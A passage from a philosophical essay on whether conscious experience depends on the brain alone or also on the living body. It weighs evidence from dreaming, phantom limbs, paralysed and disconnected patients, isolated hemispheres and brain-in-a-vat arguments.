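The tank is poor evidence for this. *Taking the body off the mind*, a brain-imaging study of people who had floated, calls *sensory deprivation* a misleading name for floating, because floating makes people more aware of their breath and heartbeat. Even if a floater felt nothing but a thought, the brain could still be processing sensory signals. It processes many that nobody feels, such as those it uses to control blood pressure. Turner gets from "no sensory experience" to "no sensory processing" by relying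 on the principle that if one kind of experience can occur without another, it can also occur without the processing behind the other. Tank experiments have not shown this, because sensory processing continues in the tank.

### Dreaming

Dreams cut people off from their surroundings more than an isolation tank does. The most vivid ones tend to come in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when the cortex is about as active as it is in someone awake. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, attribute the disconnection to changes in the chemicals that regulate the brain's activity. The ears still turn sounds into nerve signals, but sensory gating greatly reduces the effect of these signals in the cortex. Circuits in the brain stem also inhibit the motor neurons that drive the limbs, so a sleeper who dreams of running stays still. The eye muscles and the diaphragm escape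 most of this inhibition, so the eyes can move and breathing continues.

Sleep researchers study dreams by waking people up and asking what was going through their minds. People woken from REM sleep usually describe a dream, often with places, other people and some kind of plot. People woken from other stages describe dreams less often, and sometimes they are sure they experienced something but can't remember what.

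Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, provide good evidence that at least some dreams happen during sleep and aren't made up as people wake. Some of them agreed beforehand to move their eyes in a particular pattern once they knew they were dreaming, and they did so while recordings showed that they were still in REM sleep. These signals also show that the disconnection isn't complete on the output side.

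The sleeping brain is not completely cut off from sensory input either. A sleeper sprayed with water may dream of rain, and the sound of an alarm clock can become a doorbell in the dream. Pressure on a leg may appear in the dream as a strange feeling in the leg, and the sleeper's position may also affect the dream. These effects are a serious objection to the claim that dreams occur without sensory input.

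The effect of water on a sleeper's dream is a weaker objection to the claim that the brain produces most of what is in the dream. The water might explain the rain, but not the street, the old schoolfriend under the umbrella, or the missed train. The sleeper's eyes are closed in a dark room, so they are sending no information about what a street looks like. The dreamed street may still depend on past seeing, because the dreamer has presumably seen plenty of streets.

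Dreamers also usually have some kind of body in the dream, or at least a point from which they see things. Zilio thinks this is essential, because we always experience things from somewhere, as near or far, on the left or on the right. He considers this orientation a kind of bodily consciousness, but one that doesn't require an anatomical body to be present. An internalist can accept that much, because the brain could supply the orientation.

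### Blindness and stimulation of the cortex

People who go blind often still have visual experiences. Bayne and colleagues point out that they can form visual images, dream in pictures and have vivid hallucinations, and that people who lose their hearing can have similar experiences of sound. Someone whose optic nerves no longer work gets no visual signals from the eyes, so their loss of visual input is more complete than any a mask can produce.

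Doane also collected older reports of hallucinations in people with cataracts. In 1863 a doctor described at least seven patients who became delirious between the second and fourth nights after he bandaged their eyes. Another doctor saw the same delirium in a patient he had only put in a dark room before an operation. Such patients saw patterns, figures and faces. But most of them were elderly and confused, so their cases are less useful as evidence than those of blind people with clear minds who can describe their hallucinations.

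Surgeons can also produce sensations by passing a weak current through an awake patient's cortex. Stimulating the visual areas may make the patient see a flash of light, and stimulating the areas for touch may cause a tingling in the hand. Bayne and colleagues note that such stimulation can produce sights, sounds, touches and feelings from inside the body, and that it bypasses the pathways that normally carry signals from the senses to the cortex.

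This is the clearest case of replacing one cause of an experience with another, because an electrode sets off the activity in the visual cortex that the eye normally would. If the patient still sees light, then light entering the eye is a cause of that kind of experience but not part of it. However, the result only covers simple sensations, and the rest of the patient's brain is working normally. She hears the surgeon's questions and feels the table under her back. The experiment shows that the cortex can produce the experience of a flash without the eye, but not that it could do so without the rest of the brain and input from the other senses.

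### Phantom limbs

Most people who lose an arm or a leg still feel it. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93 per cent of which led to a phantom limb of some sort. People feel pain, warmth or movement in the missing limb, and some can bend the phantom at will. Some still feel a ring on a missing finger.

Phantom limbs seem to arise partly because the cut nerves in the stump keep sending signals, which the brain treats as coming from the limb. Treating the scar tissue sometimes stops the pain, and stimulating the stump sometimes brings on the phantom. But Doane found it hard to see how an injured nerve could by itself produce the feeling of a ring. The nerve might cause pain or tingling, but the person must have learnt what the ring feels like while the finger was still there. A phantom can therefore depend on signals from the stump and still include feelings that those signals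 don't supply.

The harder question is whether people can feel a limb they never had. Doane also reports a 1950 study of 24 children with amputations, in which no child who lost a limb before the age of six had a phantom. Doane thought the study far from conclusive, but it fits the idea that people must have a limb for some years before they can feel a phantom of it.

Since then, however, some people born without a limb have reported feeling a phantom of it, and a few say they can move its fingers. They are a minority, and the only evidence is their own reports, which may depend on how researchers question them. If the reports are right, a person can feel a hand that has never sent signals to the brain.

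There are two main explanations for this. The brain may develop a map of a whole human body without needing signals from every part of it. Or the person may have acquired the feeling from other sources, such as watching other people use their hands, wearing an artificial limb, or moving the opposite hand. In the second case, the phantom still depends on past input, though through the eyes or another limb. The first explanation gives more support to the idea that experience doesn't need a history of input, but even then the missing input is from only one limb. The person's brain has still developed with a lifetime of sights, sounds and touches.

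Vision seems to depend more on early input. People born blind usually report no pictures in their dreams, although they dream of voices, textures and moving about. This doesn't refute internalism, because their brains have also developed differently from sighted people's. An internalist can say that early seeing puts a brain in a condition to have visual experiences, and that any brain in the same condition would have them, however it got there.

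None of these cases tests that last claim, because all these people, like the paralysed volunteers, had brains that ordinary life had already shaped. For the claim to be true, Avicenna's floating man, who never had any sensory input, would have to have experiences.

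## Brains cut off from both senses and muscles

The paralysed volunteers could still see and hear, and the students in the McGill cubicles could still move. Someone who thinks experience needs contact with the world can argue that each group kept one form of contact, and that one was enough. Testing this objection requires people who have lost both their senses and the use of their muscles. Such people are rare, and they are hard to study because a patient who can't hear or read instructions can't be asked to imagine playing tennis.

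### A deaf and paralysed man

*Probing consciousness in a sensory-disconnected paralyzed patient* (Rohaut, Raimondo and colleagues, 2017) describes a 63-year-old man who had a stroke in his brain stem after abdominal surgery. He had also gone into septic shock, and doctors sedated him for four days. When they stopped the sedation, he became wakeful again but did nothing that looked intentional. He didn't move his limbs or face, even in response to pain. His eyes bobbed constantly without following anything. He didn't blink when something came towards them, and a loud noise didn't startle him. On the standard scales, he was in a vegetative state.

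The brain scans didn't fit that diagnosis. The stroke had damaged the lower pons and upper medulla, which suggested locked-in syndrome. A later scan showed normal white matter in the hemispheres, so the shock had probably not deprived the rest of his brain of blood. Two months after the stroke, his doctors sent him to a team in Paris that specialises in disorders of consciousness.

The Paris team found that he was deaf. Even at 110 decibels, sounds produced abnormal responses early in the hearing pathway and none in its later stages. The team blamed an ear infection, a drug he took for his transplanted kidney, and possibly the stroke. When they stimulated the nerves that carry touch, the signals reached his medulla, but the response in his cortex was missing on the left and severely abnormal on the right. He also didn't follow written instructions to move his eyes, but he may not have been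 able to read them, since his eyes never stopped bobbing and couldn't move sideways.

Since they couldn't ask him to do anything, Rohaut and his colleagues recorded his EEG with 256 electrodes and analysed it with a program trained on other patients to tell the vegetative state from the minimally conscious state, in which patients show limited but definite signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The program combines dozens of EEG features, including how irregular the signal is and how much information distant areas share. It gave a 71 per cent probability that he was minimally conscious or conscious rather than vegetative. Some of the features measure responses to sound, and his lack of such responses can't have raised that figure. The team then compared the most informative features one by one with recordings from 167 patients and 14 healthy people. The features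 that didn't depend on hearing looked most like those of conscious people.

The result encouraged the team to keep trying to communicate with him through his eyes. After a week of attempts, he followed a mirror and then other objects moving up and down. He still couldn't follow written commands, but seven days after the EEG recording, he reliably looked up or down when shown a large, high-contrast arrow pointing that way, and could continue for tens of seconds.

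To do this he had to pay attention, understand the symbol and act on it repeatedly, so he was almost certainly conscious by then. But he was no longer cut off, because he could see the arrows and respond to them. The evidence that he was conscious during the week before, when he seemed unreachable, is the classifier's score, which left a 29 per cent chance that he was in a vegetative state. His later behaviour makes the score more believable, although he may have been recovering during that week.

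He was never completely isolated either. The case report doesn't support Bayne and colleagues' description of his loss of sight, hearing and touch as complete. His pupils reacted to light, and he coughed when something irritated his airway, so signals were still entering and leaving his brain stem. His EEG changed slightly when someone opened or closed his eyes, which suggests that some light was affecting his cortex. The tests also covered only sight, hearing and touch, so they don't show what he felt from his heart, lungs and gut.

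### Guillain-Barré syndrome and ketamine

Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome can isolate someone almost as thoroughly while leaving the brain undamaged. Bayne and colleagues describe patients whose paralysis spread to the nerves of the head and whose sensory nerves also largely stopped working. Their brain scans look normal, and their EEG looks like ordinary wakefulness or is slightly slow. A few have shown brain responses to sounds or spoken commands, so they must have kept some hearing.

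Such patients can appear brain-dead at the bedside. *A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* (Ravikumar, Poysophon and colleagues, 2016) describes a 60-year-old man who had lost his brain stem and spinal reflexes but whose EEG was normal and reacted normally. His form of the disease mainly damages motor nerves, so his case is better evidence about losing output than about losing input.

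Saunders, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from a Severe Case of Fulminant Guillain–Barré Syndrome*, describe a 38-year-old man who lost all his brain-stem reflexes within 72 hours and improved substantially over the next nine months. His EEG showed an "alpha coma" pattern, in which the brain produces waves at the frequency of relaxed wakefulness, but the waves usually don't change when someone stimulates the patient. Doctors see this pattern in people in a coma, but it is harder to interpret in this case. If a patient's nerves have stopped carrying signals to the brain, his EEG might not react even if he were fully awake.

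The main evidence about how this condition feels is patients' memories. Most who recover are confused and remember little, but according to Bayne and colleagues, some recall being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed. Many patients also report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, a few of which resemble those of people in isolation tanks. These dreams and hallucinations can begin early in the illness, while patients can still move a little and communicate, so the reports alone don't show what happens after patients lose contact.

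Such memories are hard to date, and some are false. *Hallucinations in Guillain-Barré Syndrome* describes a 76-year-old man who, in his first days in hospital, saw cats in a large cage and people bringing timber to his doctor. He then needed a breathing tube and spent six weeks in intensive care. When the tube came out, he said that a member of staff had raped him. His account was highly implausible, and an investigation didn't support it. He may have been remembering a hallucination from those weeks, which would mean he was having experiences at the time, or the false memory may have formed as he recovered.

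Ketamine, an anaesthetic, isolates people for a much shorter time. At certain doses it blocks sensation from the outside world and the body well enough for surgeons to operate. But Bayne and colleagues point out that it doesn't always abolish consciousness and can cause vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. As in dreaming, the nerves are intact, but the brain stops responding normally to their signals. Because patients describe their experiences only afterwards, some may have occurred as the drug was wearing off and sensation was returning.

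The claim here is only that some experience can occur with almost no input, and a brain on ketamine is as good an example of that as any other. Ketamine also changes the brain's own activity, so a drugged brain may tell us little about a normal brain that has lost its input. This would matter if the claim were that losing input leaves experience unchanged.

### Islands of awareness

All these people could in principle regain contact with the world, which is how anyone learned what they had experienced. Bayne and colleagues ask about brains, and parts of brains, that cannot regain contact. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body, and that cannot be expressed through movement. A patient who imagines playing tennis on command, with no outward sign, is therefore not an island, because she heard the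 command.

Nobody has confirmed that an island of awareness exists. Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates, one of which is a brain kept alive outside the skull. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that pumps in fluid carrying oxygen and nutrients. Circulation through the smallest blood vessels resumed, cells worked again for several hours, and some synapses became active on their own. The EEG was flat, and there was no sign of activity coordinated across the whole brain. But the fluid contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether coordinated activity would have returned without it. Other researchers had earlier kept guinea-pig brains alive in the cold without such a substance, and electrical signals still passed through chains of several synapses.

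A pig's brain kept at body temperature, without the suppressant, would be a much better test of whether experience needs ongoing contact with a body. The cortex would still have its thalamus and brain stem, and the circuits would have developed normally. But even if such a brain were conscious, that wouldn't show that experience needs no past contact with a body, because the brain would already have spent a lifetime in a pig.

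Brain organoids have no history of contact with the world. Researchers grow these small three-dimensional structures from stem cells, which organise themselves into tissue resembling parts of a developing human brain. By 2020 organoids had produced electrical spikes and complex waves that somewhat resembled the EEG of premature babies. But they had no blood vessels and no clear anatomical layout, and Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* still describes them as rudimentary and says that most scientists don't think they are close to consciousness. If an organoid were conscious, that would be strong evidence that a brain can be conscious without past contact with the world, but the lack of consciousness in organoids would be only weak evidence that such contact is necessary, because they differ from normal brains in so many other ways.

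The remaining candidate is a cerebral hemisphere that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain. It is the only one of the three that researchers have been able to study in living people.

### The disconnected hemisphere

Hemispherotomy is a treatment for some children with severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere and doesn't respond to drugs. The surgeon cuts that hemisphere's connections to the brain stem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere, but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. In split-brain surgery, by contrast, each hemisphere keeps its own connections to the body. A hemispherotomy doesn't always isolate the hemisphere completely. Signals from the nose may still reach it, and Bayne and colleagues mention that a few connections may survive through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves.

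The children are clearly conscious afterwards, and the hemisphere that is still connected supports their consciousness. If the isolated hemisphere were also conscious, the child would have no access to its experiences and could not report them. Tobias Bauer, who studies such patients in Bonn, told Scientific American that this would mean "a second personality, a second experience, a second everything".

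*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes fMRI scans of two boys about three years after the operation. The scans tracked changes in blood oxygen to show which areas became active together. In both boys, the isolated hemisphere still had the usual networks, including those for vision, hearing and movement. This surprised the researchers because much less blood was flowing through it, little more than a third of the normal amount in the older boy.

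Blood can also produce misleading signals in such studies. In the younger boy, the isolated cortex seemed to be working together with the cerebellum, although the surgeon had cut every route between them. This link disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein. They also removed that signal before looking at the networks, which were still there.

Blauwblomme and colleagues then took a classifier trained on 45 adults with brain damage, who were either minimally conscious or vegetative, and ran it on the older boy's scans. It gave his connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients and his isolated hemisphere 0.65. "Minimally conscious" was the classifier's highest category, though it described his connected hemisphere poorly, since he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The researchers warn against treating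 the classifier's output as an absolute measure of consciousness, partly because they had trained it on patients so different from him.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied 26 people after hemispherotomy. They looked at the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people remember, plan or daydream. Only eight isolated hemispheres had little enough damage in these areas to analyse. In those eight, activity in the areas still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people. In a healthy brain, some areas outside the network also become less active as the network becomes more active, but this pattern was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Scans of two of the patients showed one network spread over both hemispheres before surgery and a separate network in each hemisphere afterwards.

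Bauer and colleagues say that this activity is necessary for consciousness, and that its presence in the isolated hemisphere doesn't prove the hemisphere is conscious. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because the network can break up under psychedelic drugs while people have vivid experiences. It can also persist in deep sleep and general anaesthesia. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) make these points in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, and they thought recordings of electrical activity would be a better guide.

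Colombo and colleagues searched a Milan hospital's records and found ten children with suitable EEG recordings from before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were between two and eleven years old at the first recording. The second recording came about 20 months after the operation on average, and almost three years after in one case. In both recordings the children were awake, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist removed every stretch with signs of epileptic activity, leaving at least three minutes of each recording.

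The researchers first measured the strength of waves slower than two per second, which are typical of deep sleep. They also measured how steeply the power of the EEG falls as frequency rises. If $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$, then roughly

$$\log P(f) \approx c + \beta \log f$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$, the spectral exponent, is the slope of the line. The exponent is normally negative. When it is $-1$, doubling the frequency halves the power, and when it is $-2$, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal. Earlier studies had found that the exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, while in locked-in patients and people dreaming under ketamine it tracks consciousness although they don't respond.

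After surgery, the slow waves became stronger and the exponent more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The opposite hemisphere showed no significant change on either measure. Colombo and colleagues compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had napped at a clinic. In the connected hemispheres, recorded while the children watched a cartoon, the exponents matched those of waking children. In the cortex that surgery isolated, the exponents had been between those of wakefulness and the lightest sleep before the operation, and afterward fell between those of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep.

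The isolated cortex's activity differed from that of ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it had no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates in a sleeping brain.

Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves are an imperfect sign of unconsciousness. In a large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time and some experience the rest of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area of the brain with wake-like activity, as happens in some sleepwalkers.

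The type of slow wave may also matter. In non-REM sleep, large, steep, isolated waves tend to go with reports of dreaming, and small, shallow, frequent ones with reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the shallow kind, which is a further reason to doubt that it dreams. But the researchers had only 19 electrodes, and they say confirming this would take a denser set.

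For now, the EEG evidence against consciousness in the isolated hemisphere seems stronger than the fMRI evidence for it. Networks like those Blauwblomme and Bauer found also persist in unconscious people, whereas slow waves this prominent are rare in people who are awake.

### Why the rest of the brain matters

Both hemispheres lost their connections to each other, but only one developed slow waves, so Colombo and colleagues infer that the main cause was the loss of input from below the cortex. Groups of cells in the brain stem normally keep the cortex active, partly by releasing chemicals that make its neurons easier to excite. The thalamus passes signals to the cortex and helps coordinate its areas. Without this input, neurons alternate between bursts of firing and silence. During the silent periods, areas of the cortex can't sustain the complex exchange of signals that many researchers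 think consciousness requires.

Animal experiments suggest that isolated cortex produces slow waves. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of cortex cut free from the tissue beneath. A slab measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced only occasional bursts, at most one every ten seconds, while one measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced regular slow waves at about one per second.

The sleeping hemisphere probably lost consciousness, but this doesn't show that experience needs contact with the world, because the operation removes the brain stem's activating input along with the sensory signals. Other cases separate the two better. In REM sleep, the senses have little effect on the cortex, but the brain stem keeps it active and people dream. In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, most sensory signals stop, but the brain stem stays healthy and the EEG stays close to normal, at least early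 on. So losing the activating input probably affects the isolated hemisphere more than losing sensory signals does.

Whether an isolated cortex could be conscious depends on whether the activating input from the brain stem or thalamus only causes experience or is also part of its physical basis. If the input is only a cause, something else could replace it. An implanted device might wake the isolated cortex with the right stimulation, and the cortex alone would then be enough for experience. If activity in the brain stem or thalamus is part of the physical basis of any experience, no isolated hemisphere could be conscious, however well a device stimulated it, though a whole brain outside the skull still could be.

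Bayne and colleagues suggest that the answer may differ between brain structures. The brain stem's activating systems might only cause the cortex to reach the right state, while parts of the thalamus that bind distant areas of cortex might be constituents of conscious experience.

Internalism is compatible with all these answers, because the brain stem and thalamus are parts of the brain. If the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, this suggests that half a cortex doesn't have the brain state that experience requires. It wouldn't be evidence that a whole brain also needs a body.

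### Judging without a report

It would be hard to tell whether a device had worked. Suppose researchers stimulated an isolated hemisphere and its slow waves gave way to the activity of an alert brain. Someone who thinks the brain stem merely causes consciousness would say the hemisphere had woken up, while someone who thinks the brain stem is a constituent of consciousness would say the tissue was still unconscious, though unusually active. Researchers couldn't settle the matter by asking, because the hemisphere has no way to report anything.

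Researchers can judge whether such a brain is conscious only by markers, which are features of brain activity validated on people who can say whether they were conscious. They measure a feature in people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and check whether it matches what those people do or say. For people who are cut off at the time, they use reports given later, after a dream or a dose of ketamine.

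One of the best markers of this sort is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure the complexity of the resulting EEG activity. The score is high when the pulse sets off varied responses in many areas, and low when it produces a simple wave that stays local or looks the same everywhere. The index doesn't require the person to hear, understand or do anything, and researchers have used it to identify consciousness in dreamers, people under ketamine and some unresponsive patients. Both Bauer and colleagues and Colombo and colleagues recommend trying it on isolated hemispheres, although Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating tissue so prone to epilepsy carries risks.

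A marker of consciousness can fail when researchers apply it to a new kind of case. The complexity score that Halder and colleagues tested gave the wrong result for awake, paralysed volunteers, and the error was detected only because the volunteers could answer questions. An isolated hemisphere couldn't answer, so a similar error would go undetected. The problem is worse with organoids, because their activity might look like a human brain's even if they experience nothing, or they might have experiences that depend on patterns nobody has seen in humans.

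Bayne and colleagues answer that scientists have solved problems like this before. The first people to build thermometers had no independent way to check them at extreme temperatures. They extended the scale little by little, compared instruments that worked in different ways, and built up a theory of heat. If several markers that work for different reasons all gave the same result for an isolated brain, and a well-supported theory explained why, that would be good evidence. But so far, fMRI and EEG seem to give conflicting evidence about whether isolated hemispheres are conscious, and theories of consciousness disagree about what to look for. Global workspace theory holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes its content widely available, and it requires sudden, widespread activity involving frontal and parietal areas. Integrated information theory predicts that consciousness comes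 in degrees, depending on how strongly the parts of the system affect one another.

The comparison with thermometers also leaves a problem for anyone who uses islands to argue against the enactive view. Researchers have validated these markers only in people with living bodies, including the dreamers and the patients under ketamine. If the body is a constituent of experience, a marker might track consciousness perfectly in all of those people and still not indicate consciousness in a brain without a body. An internalist would take a high score from a pig's brain on a BrainEx machine as evidence of consciousness, but a defender of the enactive view could accept the score and deny that the brain was conscious.

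Even a marker of consciousness that everyone trusted would show only that an isolated brain was conscious. Line 2 of the argument is the stronger claim that the brain state fixes *what* the experience is like. To test it, researchers would have to work out what an isolated brain was seeing or feeling. They have had some success in decoding the content of dreams from brain activity, but they did it by waking the sleepers and asking them, which they couldn't do with an isolated brain.

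## Whether the living body is a cause or a part of experience

Everyone who has reported an experience had a living body at the time, even if they were cut off from the world. Internalists think that processes such as the heartbeat matter only because they keep the brain in the right state. Enactivists think some of these processes are part of conscious experience itself.

### Block against Noë

Block defended the brain-only view in a 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*. He identifies the constituents of an experience with its minimal sufficient condition, which is a set of things that together guarantee the experience and would no longer do so if any one were removed. Block thinks this set includes nothing outside the brain, so the experience would occur even if the right pattern of neural activity came about without a body.

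Some things inside the skull would also count as causes of experience rather than parts of it. Byrne (2007), in lecture notes on perception, treats blood flow in the brain as a cause that consciousness needs, and activity in the upper brain stem as more plausibly part of being conscious. The core correlate of an experience isn't enough for that experience by itself, since nobody expects a patch of face-selective cortex in a bottle to see faces. Thompson and Cosmelli describe Block as if he thought the core correlate were enough, but his view is more plausible if it is about the total correlate.

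Noë thinks of perceiving as something people do, and compares it to a blind person tapping around a cluttered room. The person learns the layout gradually by skilful probing. He thinks sighted people use a similar skill when they move their eyes and head. A creature with a very different body couldn't have the same skills, so it couldn't perceive as we do.

Part of Noë's evidence comes from devices that turn camera images into touch for blind people. *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark 2009) describes how a camera on the wearer's head controls a grid of small stimulators on the back or tongue. At first wearers feel only touches, but once they have learnt how moving the camera changes the touches, the experience becomes more like vision. Objects seem to loom as they approach, and wearers duck when someone throws a ball at their heads. Noë concludes that neural activity has a visual feel because of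 how it fits into a loop of moving and sensing.

Clark thinks this confuses training with what happens afterwards. Moving the camera may tune the brain, but the tuned brain's activity may then be enough for the experience. The philosopher Susan Hurley, writing with Noë, replied that we still need to explain why this activity feels like seeing and not like touch. They explain this by saying that it belongs to the same pattern of movement and sensation as ordinary sight. Clark answers that this may be a good explanation of how the experience feels without making the movements part of the experience. Similarly, the lock a key fits explains the key's shape but isn't part of the key. Prinz (2006) looked at seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and also concluded that action is only a cause of visual experience.

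Thompson and Cosmelli think Block has misunderstood what kind of claim Noë is making. As they read him, Noë starts from the view that perceiving is interacting with the things around you, and then asks which mechanisms explain it. The brain alone can't explain an interaction, just as one dancer can't explain a waltz. But this answers Block only if the experience, and not just the perceiving, is an interaction. An internalist can agree that nobody sees a cup unless one is there, and still think that a dreamer's brain could produce an experience exactly like seeing one.

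### What a working vat would need

Thompson and Cosmelli's main argument is about being conscious at all, which they call creature consciousness, more than about particular experiences such as seeing red. They start from the internalist's brain in a vat and ask what scientists would have to build to keep it working as before. Their earlier chapter, *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010), discusses the physiology in more detail.

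A brain in a vat would have to float in a liquid that carried away its waste, and it would need blood or something like it. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. A steady supply of blood wouldn't be enough, because each area's need for it changes from moment to moment. When neurons in one area become more active, they and the cells around them release substances that change the flow in nearby blood vessels. The vat's vessels would have to respond to the same substances, so they would probably be as complicated as real ones.

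The brain also controls how much sugar is in the blood. It uses the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland to make the adrenal glands release cortisol, and it uses nerves to trigger the release of adrenaline. In response, the pancreas releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less glucose, which leaves more for the brain. The cortisol then acts on receptors in the brain, which adjust how much more the glands release. The vat would need parts that do what the glands, pancreas and muscles do, and similar systems for salt and water.

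The BrainEx machine did some of this work for pigs' brains, but its fluid suppressed neural activity, so the machine didn't have to meet the changing demands of an active brain.

Keeping up with the brain would be difficult because it generates most of its activity itself. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that it uses no more than 1 per cent of its energy to deal with demands from the environment. Its activity changes the heartbeat, breathing and the hormones in the blood, and these changes affect the brain. Scientists therefore couldn't just record the signals from a normal body and play them to the brain, because the recording would match another brain's activity and would soon stop matching this one's.

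The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought a brain in a vat might have some sort of mind, but probably not a normal one, because scientists would be unlikely to imitate the body's signals realistically. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that the thought experiment assumes the signals match the body's, and that if they do, the brain should work normally. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that the same signals don't guarantee the same brain states. Tiny differences grow in a system as complex as the brain, and random noise probably makes an exact match with a brain in a body impossible.

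This defence doesn't help the enactive view much, because noise would also make the states of two brains in identical bodies diverge. Internalists claim only that two brains in the same state have the same experience, not that brains with the same inputs stay in the same state. Thompson and Cosmelli also leave open whether a brain in a vat could still be conscious in some way if the match were looser.

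The scientists would also have to replace the signals from the eyes, ears and skin. For vision alone, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the pattern that the scene would produce. Whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes, the pattern would have to shift by the right amount at the right moment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that there are too many possible sequences of movements for any computer to calculate the right signals fast enough or store them in advance. Every burst of stimulation would also change how much fuel the brain needed. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only way to meet these demands is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it can control.

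Animal studies support the view that organs outside the brain help shape neural activity and movement. Cosmelli and Thompson describe an experiment in which infant ferrets listened through the "virtual ears" of adults. The results suggested that the auditory cortex's coding of sound location changes with age entirely because the ears grow. The feeding muscles of the sea slug *Aplysia* respond slowly, and their response depends on their recent activity, so the nervous system's commands don't fully determine the movement. Internalists can accept these findings, since they agree that the body shapes what the brain does.

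Sense organs and limbs are needed mainly for perceiving. The paralysed volunteers could not control their limbs, yet they could still think and see, and dreamers have vivid experiences with their eyes closed. The need for a life-support system that responds to the brain is a better reason to think that being conscious at all involves a body.

### Why the vat doesn't settle the matter

A vat that did all this would maintain itself in response to the brain, and would sense and act under the brain's control. Thompson and Cosmelli say it would be a substitute body. Their null hypothesis is that any working vat would be a body in the world, and they think internalists have to refute this. But the choice of null hypothesis only determines which side has to provide the evidence, and nobody has done the experiment.

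Clark is on the internalist side, but he agrees that the vat doesn't help internalists. The comparison is unfair if the vat leaves out some of the body's work, and if the vat does all of it, the thought experiment can't show that the work was unnecessary. Clark imagines a brain with damage to area MT, a part of the cortex crucial for seeing motion. Scientists connect the brain to a vat that does MT's job, and the brain sees motion again, but nobody would conclude from this that MT plays no part in normal experiences of motion.

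Clark's example shows that replacing something with a device that does the same work can't by itself settle whether it is a constituent of experience. A better test would be to stop the work without replacing it and see whether experience continues while the brain's activity stays much the same. Sudden cardiac arrest comes close to such a test, because people usually stay conscious for several seconds after the heart stops pumping. During those seconds, experience can't partly consist in the heart's beating, because the heart isn't beating. This is good evidence that the heartbeat is only a cause of experience, though it covers just one organ for a short time, while the rest of the body is still alive.

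### Separable parts and supervenience

Thompson and Cosmelli use a condition from Hurley to explain what is wrong with the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. In such an experiment, you keep everything inside a boundary the same, change what is outside, and consider whether the experience changes. Hurley pointed out that this works only if you can "unplug" the inside from one set of surroundings and plug it into another. If the inside and the outside always change together, you can't make this comparison, so you have no basis for explaining experience by the inside alone. Thompson and Cosmelli think the brain and body fail this condition, because taking the body away while keeping the brain working as before would require building another body.

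They concede, following Hurley, that experience could still supervene on the brain. To see why, write $K(x)$ for the state of a person's body outside the brain, and suppose that experience depends on both brain and body:

$$E(x) = f(B(x), K(x))$$

Now suppose that brain and body are so closely linked that the brain's state always fixes the body's, so that $K(x) = g(B(x))$. Then

$$E(x) = f(B(x), g(B(x)))$$

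and two people in the same brain state must have the same experience. Line 2 of the argument is true, even though the body is part of what the experience depends on. Two meshing gears work in the same way. The angle of one fixes the angle of the other, so every fact about the position of the pair supervenes on the first gear, but the second gear is still part of the mechanism.

This concession affects the argument about simulations. If line 2 is true only because brain and body always go together, a program that copied the brain but not the body would leave out something experience depends on. Internalists therefore need the stronger claim that the brain state would still be enough without the usual body.

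The brain and body are probably not linked as tightly as the gears. Two people could be in the same brain state for a moment while one had a slightly warmer foot. After a spinal cord injury, an infection can spread through a person's foot without them feeling it. Thompson and Cosmelli claim only that consciousness requires "some crucial set" of processes in the brain and the rest of the body, so their view doesn't require every detail of the body to matter. But their claim is hard to test until someone can say which processes are in the set.

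Their concession also doesn't cover Block's chance brain, which would have no body. They doubt that such a brain is physically possible. They ask whether it would consist only of neurons or also include blood vessels, immune cells and glia (cells that support neurons and regulate their surroundings). They also ask how it would hold together long enough to experience anything. An internalist can reply that it contains everything normally inside the skull. It might not last long, but a few seconds could be enough, since people can remain conscious briefly after their hearts stop.

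Thompson and Cosmelli say that even if such a brain could exist, it would be like a stomach outside the body that went through all its usual movements. The stomach wouldn't be digesting, and the brain wouldn't be experiencing anything. But *digesting* means breaking down food, so a stomach without food obviously isn't doing it. It isn't obvious that *experiencing* also refers to something that involves the body, since Block denies exactly that. He could say that experience is more like squeezing and secreting acid, which the stomach would still do.

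### Whether a necessary condition is a part

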